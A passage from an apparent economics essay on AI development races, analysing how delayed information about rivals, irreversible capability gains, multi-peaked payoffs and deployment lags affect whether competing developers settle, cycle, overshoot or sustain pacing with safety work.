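The reassuring part of this result cannot be assumed to hold in a larger industry. With only one rival, B equals b, and two identical firms with b below −1 drift apart even with perfectly fresh information, so the lag does not determine whether they settle. With more rivals, B can be below −1 while b is still moderate. Russell and colleagues' finding that information delays leave stability unchanged in discrete-time models cannot hold for every partial adjustment, because the four developers above settle at k = 2 but not at k = 3.

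Old figures about itself can make a developer overshoot its target even without a rival. Suppose a developer wants to reach a level of 1 and in each period adds the difference between 1 and its own level one period earlier. Starting from zero, it goes to 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and then back to 1. It keeps adding after it has reached the target because its figures do not yet include its latest addition. In continuous time, Howroyd and Russell's condition guarantees stability if the delay in a firm's own figures is at most half an adjustment time. For two firms with slopes of −1/2 and equal delays, Guerrini and colleagues find that the exact limit is about 1.05 adjustment times.

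An AI developer presumably knows roughly what it has built. But it would still make this mistake if it ordered computing power based on what was already running and forgot what was still on order. A developer whose tests of its own systems take months might make it too.

Several models show that late information about rivals can be harmful even when there are few firms. *Dynamic Oligopolies and Intertemporal Demand Interaction* lets past sales affect present demand, for example because buyers of durable goods don't need another one yet, or because consumers form habits. The equilibrium is stable under realistic conditions when information is current, but it may become unstable when firms learn of competitors' outputs late. Habit is plausible for AI, where a company that has built its software around one system may be slow to switch.

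*Delay-Dependent and Delay-Independent Stability of Cournot Duopoly Model with Tax Evasion* (Itzá-Ortiz, Villafuerte-Segura and Alvarado-Santos, 2021) studies two firms that each choose how much to produce and how much revenue to declare to the tax authority. The second firm follows the first after a delay. The equilibrium is stable at any delay if the cost of producing one more unit lies in a certain range. Outside this range, a long enough delay causes oscillations. An AI developer that chooses both its capability and its spending on safety also makes two linked choices, so the theorem for firms that each choose a single number does not automatically apply to it.

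Giving only one firm newer information can make adjustment more stable. *Effect of information asymmetry in Cournot duopoly game with bounded rationality* (Ueda, 2018) models firms that don't know their best response. Each firm changes its output in the direction that raises its profit, and makes larger changes when profit rises more steeply. If both firms respond to last period's outputs, the equilibrium is stable as long as a measure combining adjustment speed with market size stays below 2. If one firm sees the other's new output before choosing its own, the limit rises to 3. However, staying below the limit guarantees a return to equilibrium only after small disturbances. Above about 2.75, the firms return to the equilibrium of 1/3 if they start at 0.33, but fall into a three-period cycle if they start at 0.1.

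A lag can even stabilize a market in which firms follow different rules. Culda and colleagues simulate four private firms that jump to their best responses alongside a state-owned firm that moves gradually toward higher social benefit. Without lags, the equilibrium becomes unstable when the state-owned firm's adjustment speed exceeds 1.185. It stays stable up to about 1.43 when the private firms' figures for the state-owned firm are five periods old and the other figures are three periods old. Lags of two, two and ten periods bring the limit back to 1.185. At that speed the swings reverse every period, so it matters whether an old figure comes from the same side of the swing as the current one. A regulator could hardly rely on such timing, particularly when lags vary from release to release.

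### A delayed arms race

Cournot's firms hold back when a rival expands. Countries in an arms race do the opposite, and the standard model comes from Lewis Richardson, who wanted to explain the causes of war. In his equations, a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when its own weapons become expensive to maintain. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay to both effects. For two identical countries with arms levels x and y, their basic model is

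dx/dt = f · y(t − τ) − c · x(t − τ) + g

and the same with x and y exchanged. Here f measures fear of the rival, c the burden of a country's own weapons, and g a fixed hostility. A country that reached its best response would hold (f · y + g)/c, so the reaction slope is f/c. Without a delay, the arms levels settle if f is smaller than c. With one, they settle only if

τ < π / (2(c + f))

If c = 1 and f = 1/2, the limit on the delay is about 1.05. W. W. Hill, who added a time lag to Richardson's model in 1978, put it three times higher, and Faria and Martynyuk corrected his figure. The limit is also about 1.05 for Guerrini's two firms with equal delays, although firms and countries react to their rivals in opposite directions. The direction doesn't affect the limit because an error passing between two rivals is multiplied by a reaction slope twice before it returns to its source, so the sign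 cancels.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. Their single delay, τ, covers intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and the construction of factories. In their equations, the result comes from the delay in each country's response to its *own* level. If only the news about the rival is late, so that c · x(t) replaces c · x(t − τ), the two countries settle into equilibrium at any delay as long as f is below c.

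The equation describes a government that decides today how many weapons to *add*, then adds that number after a delay τ without checking what has changed. AI developers may act similarly when they sign large contracts for data centres years ahead. If they can cancel or resize those contracts as their own position changes, the limit does not apply to them.

Past the limit, the outcome depends on how hostility grows with the size of the arsenals. In the cases Faria and Martynyuk work out fully, hostility that levels off tends to produce a lasting cycle of build-up and relaxation, while hostility that accelerates can turn a small disturbance into runaway escalation. They also give several conditions that each guarantee stability when reactions change over time. One is that the product of response strength and delay stays below 1/e, or about 0.37. A system can exceed this value and still be stable.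 With constant reactions and identical countries, stability fails only when the product reaches π/2, or about 1.57.

In Richardson's model, countries that overshoot disarm because of the burden of their weapons. The cycle requires this decline, but a developer's accumulated capability does not decline.

### Overshoot that developers cannot undo

Under the theorems on weak reactions, a developer can overshoot as long as it later comes back down. If capability can only rise, every path eventually settles, because levels that never fall and cannot exceed some limit must converge. The lag then affects the levels at which they settle.

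In the earlier example, two developers have a best response of 1 − x/2 and m = 1/2, and both start at zero. With k = 0, they never pass the equilibrium of 2/3. With k = 2, each still sees its rival at zero when it makes its second and third moves, so both move to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each learns that the other has started only after reaching 0.875.

If x is deployment, the developers fall through 0.813 and 0.719 to about 0.617, then return to 2/3. If x is capability, which cannot fall, they stay at 0.875. Each would now prefer to be at 0.563, and each gets a payoff of 0.22, about half of the 0.44 it would get at the equilibrium. This happens even though B is −1/2, well inside the range where levels that can fall converge whatever the lag.

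In general, both developers reach 1 − (1 − m)^(k + 1) before either sees any progress by the other. With m = 1/2, this is 0.75 for k = 1 and about 0.94 for k = 3. Building more slowly greatly reduces the overshoot. With m = 1/4 and k = 2, the two developers peak at 0.69, just above equilibrium. Adding rivals increases the overshoot, because the equilibrium falls while the rise before developers see each other's progress stays the same. Four developers with m = 1/2 and k = 3 all end up at about 0.94, more than twice their equilibrium of 0.4. The ratchet prevents the growing swings of the earlier example by keeping every developer at the peak of the first swing.

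This kind of overshoot requires strategic substitutes. With complements and B below 1, developers that start at zero underestimate how advanced their rivals are, so they aim too low. However long the lag, they approach the equilibrium from below and never pass it.

The outcome also depends on which developer is late. Suppose one developer has current information while the other still has k = 2, and neither can lower its capability. The informed developer sees its rival advancing and stops at 0.625, while the late one continues to 0.875.

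| Information | Final levels | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both current | 0.667 and 0.667 | 0.44 and 0.44 |
| One current, one late | 0.625 and 0.875 | 0.31 and 0.44 |
| Both late | 0.875 and 0.875 | 0.22 and 0.22 |

The developer with older information loses almost nothing from the delay, because its ignorance has the same effect as a commitment to advance, and the better-informed rival accommodates it. Better monitoring would raise its own payoff only from 0.438 to 0.444, but would raise its rival's from 0.31 to 0.44. It therefore has little reason to improve its monitoring, even though the two developers together would gain.

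The informed developer, by contrast, would raise its own payoff by about 0.13 if it opened its programme to its rival from the start. When both developers receive information late, a developer gains more from letting its rival see its programme promptly (0.22) than from seeing its rival's promptly (0.09). With complements, the same openness would encourage the rival to advance sooner, so a developer would need to know the sign of the reaction slope before deciding what to reveal.

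## Payoffs with more than one peak

In the examples so far, a small move by a rival has usually changed a developer's best response only slightly. When a payoff has several peaks, a small move can make the best response jump. Two developers may then cycle forever in a market where they would otherwise settle, however delayed their information.

A fixed cost is enough to cause this. In the two-developer market with a payoff of x × (2 − x − y), suppose that any developer above zero also pays 0.36 per period for a computing cluster. Its best positive level is still 1 − y/2, which earns (1 − y/2)² before the cluster's cost. That exceeds 0.36 only if the rival's level is below 0.8. So as the rival's level rises from 0 to 0.8, the best response falls smoothly from 1 to 0.6, and then it drops to 0.

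The equilibrium at 2/3 remains, and developers that start between 0.4 and 0.8 converge to it. But if both start at zero, they jump to 1, can't cover the cost of their clusters, shut down, and jump to 1 again. An analyst who knew only the reaction slope at the equilibrium, −1/2, would expect them to converge. If the cluster costs 0.49, a developer's best response drops to 0 once its rival passes 0.6, so 2/3 is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibria left have one developer at 1 and the other at 0.

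AI developers have other reasons to avoid intermediate levels of capability. If most customers choose the best system, a developer slightly behind the leader earns little more than one far behind, while a small lead is worth a great deal. A developer also gains little from a system that falls just short of being able to speed up research, as in the earlier example. If systems above some level of capability could cause a disaster, a developer may do best either just below that level or far enough above it for the extra profit to outweigh the risk. If the disaster would hit everyone, a developer has less reason to stay below that level once a rival has passed it.

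### When one leap provokes another

Suppose two developers each have payoff peaks at levels 0.2 and 0.9, and every other level gives a lower payoff. Staying at 0.2 gives a payoff of 1 minus the rival's level, because customers move to a more advanced rival. Jumping to 0.9 gives a payoff of 0.5, whatever the rival's level.

| Developer's choice | Rival at 0.2 | Rival at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
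| Leap to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer prefers to hold when its rival's level is below 0.5 and to leap when it is above, so the levels are strategic complements. There are two equilibria, one where both developers hold and one where both leap. Both developers prefer the first, but once both have leapt, neither wants to go back alone.

If m = 1 and the developers start at 0.2 and 0.9, the one at 0.2 sees a rival at 0.9 and moves up to 0.9, while the other sees a rival at 0.2 and moves down to 0.2. They swap again every k + 1 periods, forever. Each gets an average payoff of 0.3, which is worse than in either equilibrium.

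If the developers move in turn, the cycle ends after one move, when the first mover joins its rival. Both then stay at 0.9 if the developer at 0.2 moved first, or at 0.2 if the developer at 0.9 did. A ratchet on capability also ends the cycle, but always at 0.9, since only the lower developer can move.

Partial adjustment leads to the same outcome. With m = 1/2 and k = 0, both developers move to 0.55, see that their rival is above 0.5, and continue towards 0.9. But moving halfway makes less sense here than in Cournot's market, because doing half the work needed to reach a threshold may bring none of the benefit.

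With a lag, a single mistake can set off repeated leaps. Suppose k = 3 and both developers are holding when one leaps for one period and then withdraws. Its rival responds four periods later with a one-period leap, and the first developer responds to that after another four periods. Between leaps, both appear to have settled.

Moving from one equilibrium to the other can be hard to reverse. Both equilibria exist as long as the payoff from leaping is between 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose both developers are holding when the payoff is 0.5, and cheaper chips gradually raise it. They both leap only once it passes 0.8. If the payoff then falls back to 0.5, they stay at a level of 0.9, and even developers that can lower their levels will not do so until the payoff falls below 0.1.

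In a larger group, it may take several leaps to make the rest follow. Suppose there are five developers and the payoff from holding is 1 minus the average of the rivals' levels. A developer that sees one rival at 0.9 and three at 0.2 gets 0.625 from holding, so it holds. If it sees two at 0.9 and two at 0.2, holding yields only 0.45, so it leaps. One developer's leap therefore dies out if it can be reversed, but two simultaneous leaps spread to all five within two periods when k = 0. The same happens if every developer wrongly believes that two rivals have leapt: all five leap, and what they see next confirms the belief.

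### Equilibria in spite of jumps

A theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955 implies that, with complements, an equilibrium exists even if best responses jump. The case of two identical developers can be shown on a graph that plots one developer's best response against its rival's level, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The best-response curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no best response is below the lowest possible level, and ends on or below it, because none is above the highest. With complements, the curve can jump up but never down, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is an equilibrium.

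In the 1970s, Donald Topkis showed that a player's best response in a game never falls as rivals raise their levels, if a rise in rivals' levels always makes a further step up more valuable to that player. This holds however many peaks a developer's payoff has in its own level. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) contrasts this approach, which relies on order and monotonicity, with the classic one based on convexity.

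Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that such games have a lowest and a highest equilibrium. They use the elimination argument that led two Cournot firms to 2/3. With complements, both ends of the surviving range always converge to equilibria. If both converge to the same equilibrium, the developers could find it by reasoning alone. If every developer loses when its rivals advance, as in the hold-or-leap example, the lowest equilibrium is the best one for all of them.

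The same theory covers payoffs that are complements only in percentage terms, an assumption like the one in *Racing to Ruin*. Taking the logarithm of a payoff turns percentage gains into ordinary ones without changing which choice is best. Milgrom and Roberts use this method on Jennifer Reinganum's model of a patent race.

Their theorem on adjustment puts unusually loose limits on how old information can be. It applies to any process they call adaptive, meaning that for any date T, there is a later date after which every choice makes sense as a response to levels within the range that rivals have chosen since T. A developer with a fixed lag and m = 1 meets this condition, because k + 1 periods after T, all the figures it uses date from T or later. So does a developer whose lag varies, as long as it eventually stops using each old figure. All such developers end up between the lowest and highest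 equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, they converge to it, however late their information and however many peaks their payoffs have.

If there are several equilibria, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developers stop moving. The two that swap places forever stay within its limits, because 0.2 and 0.9 are the lowest and highest equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that in some games the limits are too wide to help much.

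One example is an arms race in which a country's benefit depends on how far it is ahead, with each further step adding less. The cost function for weapons can have any shape, so a country might have to pay a large sum before it gets anything useful. More weapons on one side always raise the value of an extra weapon on the other, so an equilibrium exists. In a second version, weapons accumulate and wear out over time, and a country can stop building but can't scrap what it has. If the cost of building rises ever more steeply, there is only one equilibrium between identical countries, and they converge to it from any starting point if they revise their plans adaptively.

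That second version fits AI capability better than Richardson's equations do, but it assumes that each step forward adds less benefit than the last, which is hard to defend for a winner-take-all race. A developer just behind its rival gains far more from the step that puts it ahead than from the step before. Once a rival is far enough ahead, another advance by the rival may make the developer give up, so best responses can jump down as well as up.

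### Room for only one leader

With the payoffs swapped, leaping yields 1 minus the rival's level, because the market for the most advanced systems has room for only one developer, and holding always yields 0.5. A developer leaps if its rival's level is below 0.5 and holds if it is above. The best response jumps down across the diagonal without touching it, so no equilibrium has both developers at the same level. In each equilibrium, one developer leaps and gets 0.8, while the other holds and gets 0.5.

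If both developers start at 0.2, both leap to the top of the market, find it crowded and retreat. They keep switching between the two levels, spending k + 1 periods at each, and their payoffs alternate between 0.1 and 0.5. If one had moved first and the other had seen it, the second would have stayed at 0.2.

With a lag of k periods, a developer that leaps up to k periods after its rival still sees the rival at 0.2. With k = 0, the two collide only if they leap in the same period, but with k = 3, they collide if their leaps are up to three periods apart. If they can't lower their capability, a collision leaves both at 0.9 with a payoff of 0.1, although either would gain by stepping back.

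This pattern does not depend on the particular numbers used. Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-breaking in two-player games via strategic substitutes and diagonal nonconcavity*, construct two general classes of games between identical players in which every pure-strategy equilibrium has the players choosing different actions. Both classes combine a non-concave payoff with some form of strategic substitutes. Amir and colleagues apply the idea to firms that invest in research or capacity before competing for customers. So one AI developer may be far ahead of another even if it did not start with better people or more money.

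Unequal positions can still bring equal rewards. *A Mirage of Market Allocation* (Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz, 2014) models internet providers that choose their speed of service. Each provider first wants as many customers as possible, and then the slowest and cheapest service that will keep them. There is exactly one equilibrium for every ranking of the providers from fastest to slowest, and a provider has the same number of customers whatever its rank. If providers move one at a time, they reach an equilibrium in a few rounds.

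With two developers, substitutes can't prevent an equilibrium, because reversing the scale for one developer turns them into complements. If the first developer's level is measured upwards and the second's downwards, holding back counts as "more" for the second, so an advance by the first makes the second want "more". Milgrom and Roberts credit the economist Xavier Vives with applying this to Cournot's two firms. Reversing a scale doesn't work with three developers, because two of them have to be measured in the same direction and are still substitutes for each other.

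Three developers may have no equilibrium in which each settles on a definite level. Suppose A competes mainly with B, B with C, and C with A, and each prefers to leap if its main rival holds and to hold if that rival leaps. If A leaps, C holds, so B leaps, and A should have held. If A holds, C leaps, so B holds, and A should have leapt. The developers therefore keep changing their levels even if they take turns adjusting.

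Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, says that the analogue of Tarski's theorem for falling best responses is wrong. However, an equilibrium does exist, even when best responses jump, if each developer responds only to the sum of its rivals' levels and lowers its own level when that sum rises. William Novshek argued this in 1985. Kukushkin doubts that Novshek's text amounts to a proof, but he gave a rigorous one himself in 1994.

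His 2005 theorem allows weighted sums in which a developer races after some rivals and yields to others. The weights must be reciprocal, meaning A's level counts as much for B as B's does for A. With such weights, developers who have a finite number of options and move one at a time reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps. The ring of three is not reciprocal, because A watches B but B ignores A. Reciprocity is also doubtful among AI developers, since a small company probably watches the market leader more closely than the leader watches it.

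Other work relaxes the assumptions about how rivals' levels combine. *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* (2006) covers firms that can produce only in whole units. In *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, Kukushkin (2015) rules out cycles for many ways of combining levels. In *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*, Amir and De Castro (2013) set conditions for two developers of different types. One developer's best response must rise continuously with its rival's level, while the other's can jump up or decline gradually but cannot jump down.

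Two developers trying to become the sole leader meet Kukushkin's conditions, yet they still cycle if they start level and move together.

### Winner takes all

In an *all-pay* race, the developer that spends the most wins the whole prize, and the losers still pay what they spent. A developer's level x is its spending on computing power in one period, and the developer can spend less in the next. In this example, the prize is 1, two developers choose x in steps of 0.1, and they share the prize if they tie.

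The best response is to go one step above the rival as long as this costs less than the prize. Against a rival at 0.9, one more step would use up the whole prize, so the developer does equally well by spending nothing. If developers spend nothing in that case, two that start at 0 climb together to 0.9, fall to 0 and climb again. The cycle takes 10 periods with k = 0 and 40 with k = 3.

This cycle continues even when the developers move in turn. One spends 0.1, the other spends 0.2, and so on until one spends 0.9 and the other drops out. The remaining developer then cuts its spending to 0.1, because that is now enough to win, and its rival returns at 0.2.

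The ratchet on capability rules out such a cycle but may lead to a worse outcome, in which developers spend more than the prize is worth. Once a developer has paid for a level and can't get the money back, only the cost of the next step matters. If two developers are tied at 0.9, another step costs 0.1 and would win the other half of the prize, worth 0.5, as long as the rival doesn't also take a step. The same is true at 1 and at 1.1, so developers that look only one step ahead can keep spending.

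### Whether randomness ends the cycles

In all these cycles, developers follow a fixed rule without error, but real companies are less predictable. Some games have an equilibrium only if players choose at random. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, and Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, derives new conditions under which an equilibrium exists without randomness.

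Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, work out the random equilibria of the all-pay race when spending can be any amount. With two equal developers and a prize of 1, each picks a spending level between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely. A developer that spends x against such a rival wins with probability x, so every level gives the same expected payoff, x − x = 0. Each spends 1/2 on average, so their expected total spending equals the prize.

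With three or more equal developers, there are infinitely many equilibria, but average total spending still equals the prize. Average spending is lower when two developers value the prize differently. If the prize is worth 1 to the first and 0.5 to the second, the second stays out half the time and total spending averages 0.375. When a stronger leader faces several equal challengers, Baye and colleagues find that spending is highest if just one challenger takes part.

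In the race with steps of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which each developer picks one of the ten levels from 0 to 0.9 with equal probability and gets 0.05 on average. In the cycle, each developer also spends a tenth of its time at each level and gets 0.05 on average. The two differ only in the order in which the levels are chosen. In the cycle, the developers are always tied, and either could win by predicting the other's next step and going one higher. Milgrom and Roberts criticize the best-response rule because players who follow it can go round a cycle that they "somehow fail to notice".

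A developer that responds only to its rival's last observed level almost always has a single best choice, so it never needs to randomize. In *fictitious play*, a 1951 model of how players learn, each player instead responds to all of its rival's past choices. Julia Robinson proved that year that fictitious play converges in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley later found a different kind of two-player game in which it cycles forever.

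The race between two equal developers behaves like the games in Robinson's theorem because adding the rival's spending to each developer's payoff makes the two payoffs always sum to 1, without changing either developer's best response. So if both developers keep long records, the frequencies of their spending levels approach an equilibrium, although the levels themselves never stop changing.

If two developers choose at random whether to leap, both may do so even though there is room for only one leader. In the equilibrium where they use the same strategy, each leaps with probability 3/7, so both leap about 18 per cent of the time. If they can't reverse their leaps, they are stuck with the worst outcome.

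Occasional mistakes do little to stop developers from swapping places in the hold-or-leap example. Suppose each developer picks the wrong level 5 per cent of the time. If one of them errs while they are swapping, they end up at the same level, but another mistake then starts the swapping again. In the long run, they are at different levels half the time, whatever the lag.

Developers may make fewer mistakes when they lose more by them. A developer that should leap loses 0.4 by holding, and one that should hold loses 0.3 by leaping. If the first mistake happens 2 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, the developers are at different levels 41 per cent of the time, leap together 51 per cent and hold together only 8 per cent. This noise favours leaping together, the equilibrium both developers like less, because a developer loses more by leaving it by mistake.

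Randomness in *when* developers move is more effective. If each has an even chance of staying put in any period, eventually only one moves, and after that neither wants to move. This takes two periods on average when k = 0 but almost six when k = 1, because the delay means a developer may still act on what it saw before the two matched. Random timing also works when there is room for only one leader, but not in the all-pay race, where no pair of levels would make both developers stop.

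Chance may also affect who wins. Baye and colleagues note that the all-pay race is the extreme case of a contest in which a developer at x beats a rival at y with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). A higher r makes a small lead more decisive, and the all-pay race is the limit as r grows. The contest for a prize discussed earlier has r = 1. For two equal developers and a prize of 1, there is an equilibrium with both at r/4 as long as r is at most 2. When r is above 2, r/4 is more than the half of the prize that each can expect, so both would rather quit.

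Whether a small lead is decisive probably varies by AI market. Customers who choose an assistant partly out of habit keep r low, while a system that speeds up the development of its own successors could make r very high.

Ghosh and Goldberg found that very unequal players can cycle even at r = 1. Ghosh shows that the starting points that lead to such cycles are not isolated exceptions, so a small random disturbance would not necessarily end the cycling. He also observes, without a formal proof, that cycles become unlikely when the cost of effort rises more steeply.

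## Equilibrium models of firms that look ahead but see rivals late

Developers fall into these cycles because they react to their rivals' last moves without anticipating the next ones. A forward-looking developer may hold back because it expects its rivals to retaliate if it doesn't. In models with forward-looking developers, late information matters because it delays that retaliation.

### Restraint in a repeated market

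In the two-developer market, mutual restraint at a level of 1/2 earns each developer 1/2 per period, cheating on it earns 9/16, and the equilibrium at 2/3 earns 4/9. Suppose both play a *grim trigger*, which means that they stay at 1/2 until they see the other leave it, and then choose 2/3 forever. With an information lag of k periods, a cheat gets 9/16 for k + 1 periods and 4/9 after that. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff a period from now. Cheating does not pay if

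δᵏ⁺¹ ≥ (9/16 − 1/2) / (9/16 − 4/9) = 9/17

So δ must be at least 0.53 when k = 0, 0.73 when k = 1 and 0.85 when k = 3. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) derives the general form of the k = 1 condition for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

The condition for restraint depends only on how heavily a developer discounts the future over the whole time its cheating stays hidden. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, developers in this market would still show restraint even if cheating stayed hidden for six years.

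News about rivals rarely arrives on a fixed schedule. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) extends the *folk theorem* to games where information about past moves arrives after random delays. The theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. In one of the paper's models, a player either eventually gets an almost perfect signal of each past move or never gets one. In the other, the signals are less accurate, and the players also exchange messages at the end of each period.

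In both models the players deliberately wait to respond until everybody has very probably received the relevant news. A player that retaliated at once might look like a cheat to somebody who had not yet heard about the original offence. But waiting gives the real cheat more time to profit, so the players have to be more patient than they would need to be with instant news. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) reaches a similar result for fixed delays that differ from one pair of players to another. The folk theorem still holds, but in an example with moderately patient players, fewer of the usual equilibria remain.

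All this assumes that the players face the same game after the delay as before it. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) explains that delayed responses are harder to construct when the game can move to a different state before the delay expires. This applies to AI developers, because by the time anyone retaliates, the developer that cheated has built a capability that it will keep.

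### Pacing at the speed of safety work

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose at every moment how fast to add to their capability, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Before any disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate

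exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability level, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Profits rise at rate α as the firm itself advances and fall at rate β as its rival does. If both advance together, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β. Development has no direct cost.

Let D be the amount by which the more advanced firm exceeds the safety threshold. The hazard is zero when D is zero or negative. When D is positive, the hazard is λ₀ + φ(D), where φ starts at zero, never falls, and rises less and less steeply. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Since the hazard depends on how far capability exceeds safety, a system that is too advanced remains dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up.

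One of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate r of 3. We can add a constant hazard λ above the threshold and start both firms exactly on it. If they pace, their profits grow at rate 1/2 without risk, so their future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit. If they race, their profits grow at rate 1 but may end at any moment, so their future profits are worth 1/(2 + λ) times the current rate. Pacing is better for both when λ is above 0.5.

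When λ is below 0.5, the firms do not pace forever in any equilibrium. A firm that races from the threshold is always at least as advanced as its rival, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit. It can therefore secure a payoff of 1/(2 + λ) whatever its rival does, which is more than it would get from pacing.

Between 0.5 and 1, there is an equilibrium with pacing and another with racing. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If two firms are level and one slows down while the other races, the slower firm loses profits without changing the hazard, because the faster firm is now the one that exceeds the safety threshold.

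A leader, by contrast, can lower the hazard by slowing down. When it slows from 1 to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example, and avoids a hazard of λ. If λ is above 1, a leader would rather pace for a while even against a rival that it expects to race forever. Pacing is then still an equilibrium, but racing from every possible position no longer is.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Where the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold, at a level of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader expects its rival to pace after catching up, it slows down, and both firms stay safe from then on. If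 it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down until the rival draws level earns it 0.3396 per unit of current profit, while racing immediately earns 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more, so it races.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can.

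Whether firms pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. In the constant-hazard example with λ = 0.8, two level firms pause only if safety work can catch up within about 0.1 units of time. If catching up would take longer, the lost growth and continuing danger make waiting worth less than racing. The strategy that keeps firms on the threshold therefore has them race once they are well past it.

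Cooperation between the firms can still be dangerous. If r + λ is below α and λ lies between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing above the threshold, and both expect to earn more than they would by pacing. They also find that the danger is limited when r is above α and safety moves at more than half of top speed. A firm can then guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's fear of losing its profits. Any equilibrium must give the firm at least that much, which rules out paths with too high a chance of disaster.

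### The longest lag that sustains pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study late information by adding the deployment lag L, which delays both news of a system and its profits and risks. Both firms have been pacing, and each plans to race forever if it learns that the other has not.

Suppose one firm starts racing secretly at time 0. Its rival notices at time L, when the first of the faster systems comes out, and immediately starts racing too. But the rival's faster systems don't reach the market until time 2L. From then on, both firms' released systems advance at the same speed, and the first firm stays ahead by L(1 − g).

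The lag delays the rewards of pacing and cheating equally, so that delay has no effect on the choice between them. If B(L) is the value of cheating, measured in the same way as the value of pacing, then

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) · ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

where Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated after s units of racing. The first integral covers the period when the rival's released systems are still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The factor in front of the second integral is the benefit of the permanent lead. B rises with L, so there is a longest lag at which cheating is still no better than pacing.

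With the numbers above and a constant hazard, Λ(s) is λs. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives a longest lag of

L* = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)] / (1.5 + λ)

for hazards from 0.5 up to 1.

| Hazard λ | Value of pacing | Value of joint racing | Value of cheating if never detected | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
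| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | any |

If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year, and a hazard of 0.6 is 6 per cent a year. At that hazard, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of ten months but not eleven. At 9.5 per cent a year, they can sustain it with a lag of more than eight years. At 10 per cent or more, racing is so dangerous that a firm would gain nothing from cheating even if it were never detected, so pacing no longer depends on retaliation.

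The threat of retaliation is credible when the hazard is below 1. A firm that has discovered the cheating does best by racing, whatever it believes about the rival's unreleased systems, because the extra profit from each step outweighs the largest possible increase in risk.

A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. From a level start, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, even far above 1, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind while its rival's racing keeps the hazard unchanged. This is compatible with the earlier result for high hazards, which requires racing to be the best choice from every position, including a lead. A Nash equilibrium requires this only along the path the firms follow.

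Late information can make pacing fail here without causing any overshooting. When the lag is below L*, both firms move steadily along the safety threshold. Above L*, pacing fails because each firm can see in advance that it would gain by cheating, and once the firms start racing, they continue. The linear instability caused by old information needed at least four developers in the example market, whereas deterrence can fail with only two.

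Slower responses helped to settle an oscillating market, but here a rival's slow response gives the cheat more time to build a lead. Limiting top speed would help, because it shrinks the lead that a cheat can build in secret. If a cap on computing power cut top speed from 1 to 0.8 in the example, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.6. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing would then survive any lag, rather than only lags up to 0.09.

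Firms could also commit to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and reveal the firms' progress. If each firm then saw the other's internal systems without delay, a firm that cheated could expect only the payoff from both firms racing.

Patience helps less here than in an ordinary repeated market, where enough of it makes up for any lag, because a more patient firm gives more weight both to the race it would set off and to a lead that never disappears. At a hazard of 0.6, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises L* from 0.09 to 0.14. As the discount rate approaches 1, the lowest value the model permits, L* rises toward a limit of 0.41.

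### Stopping for good

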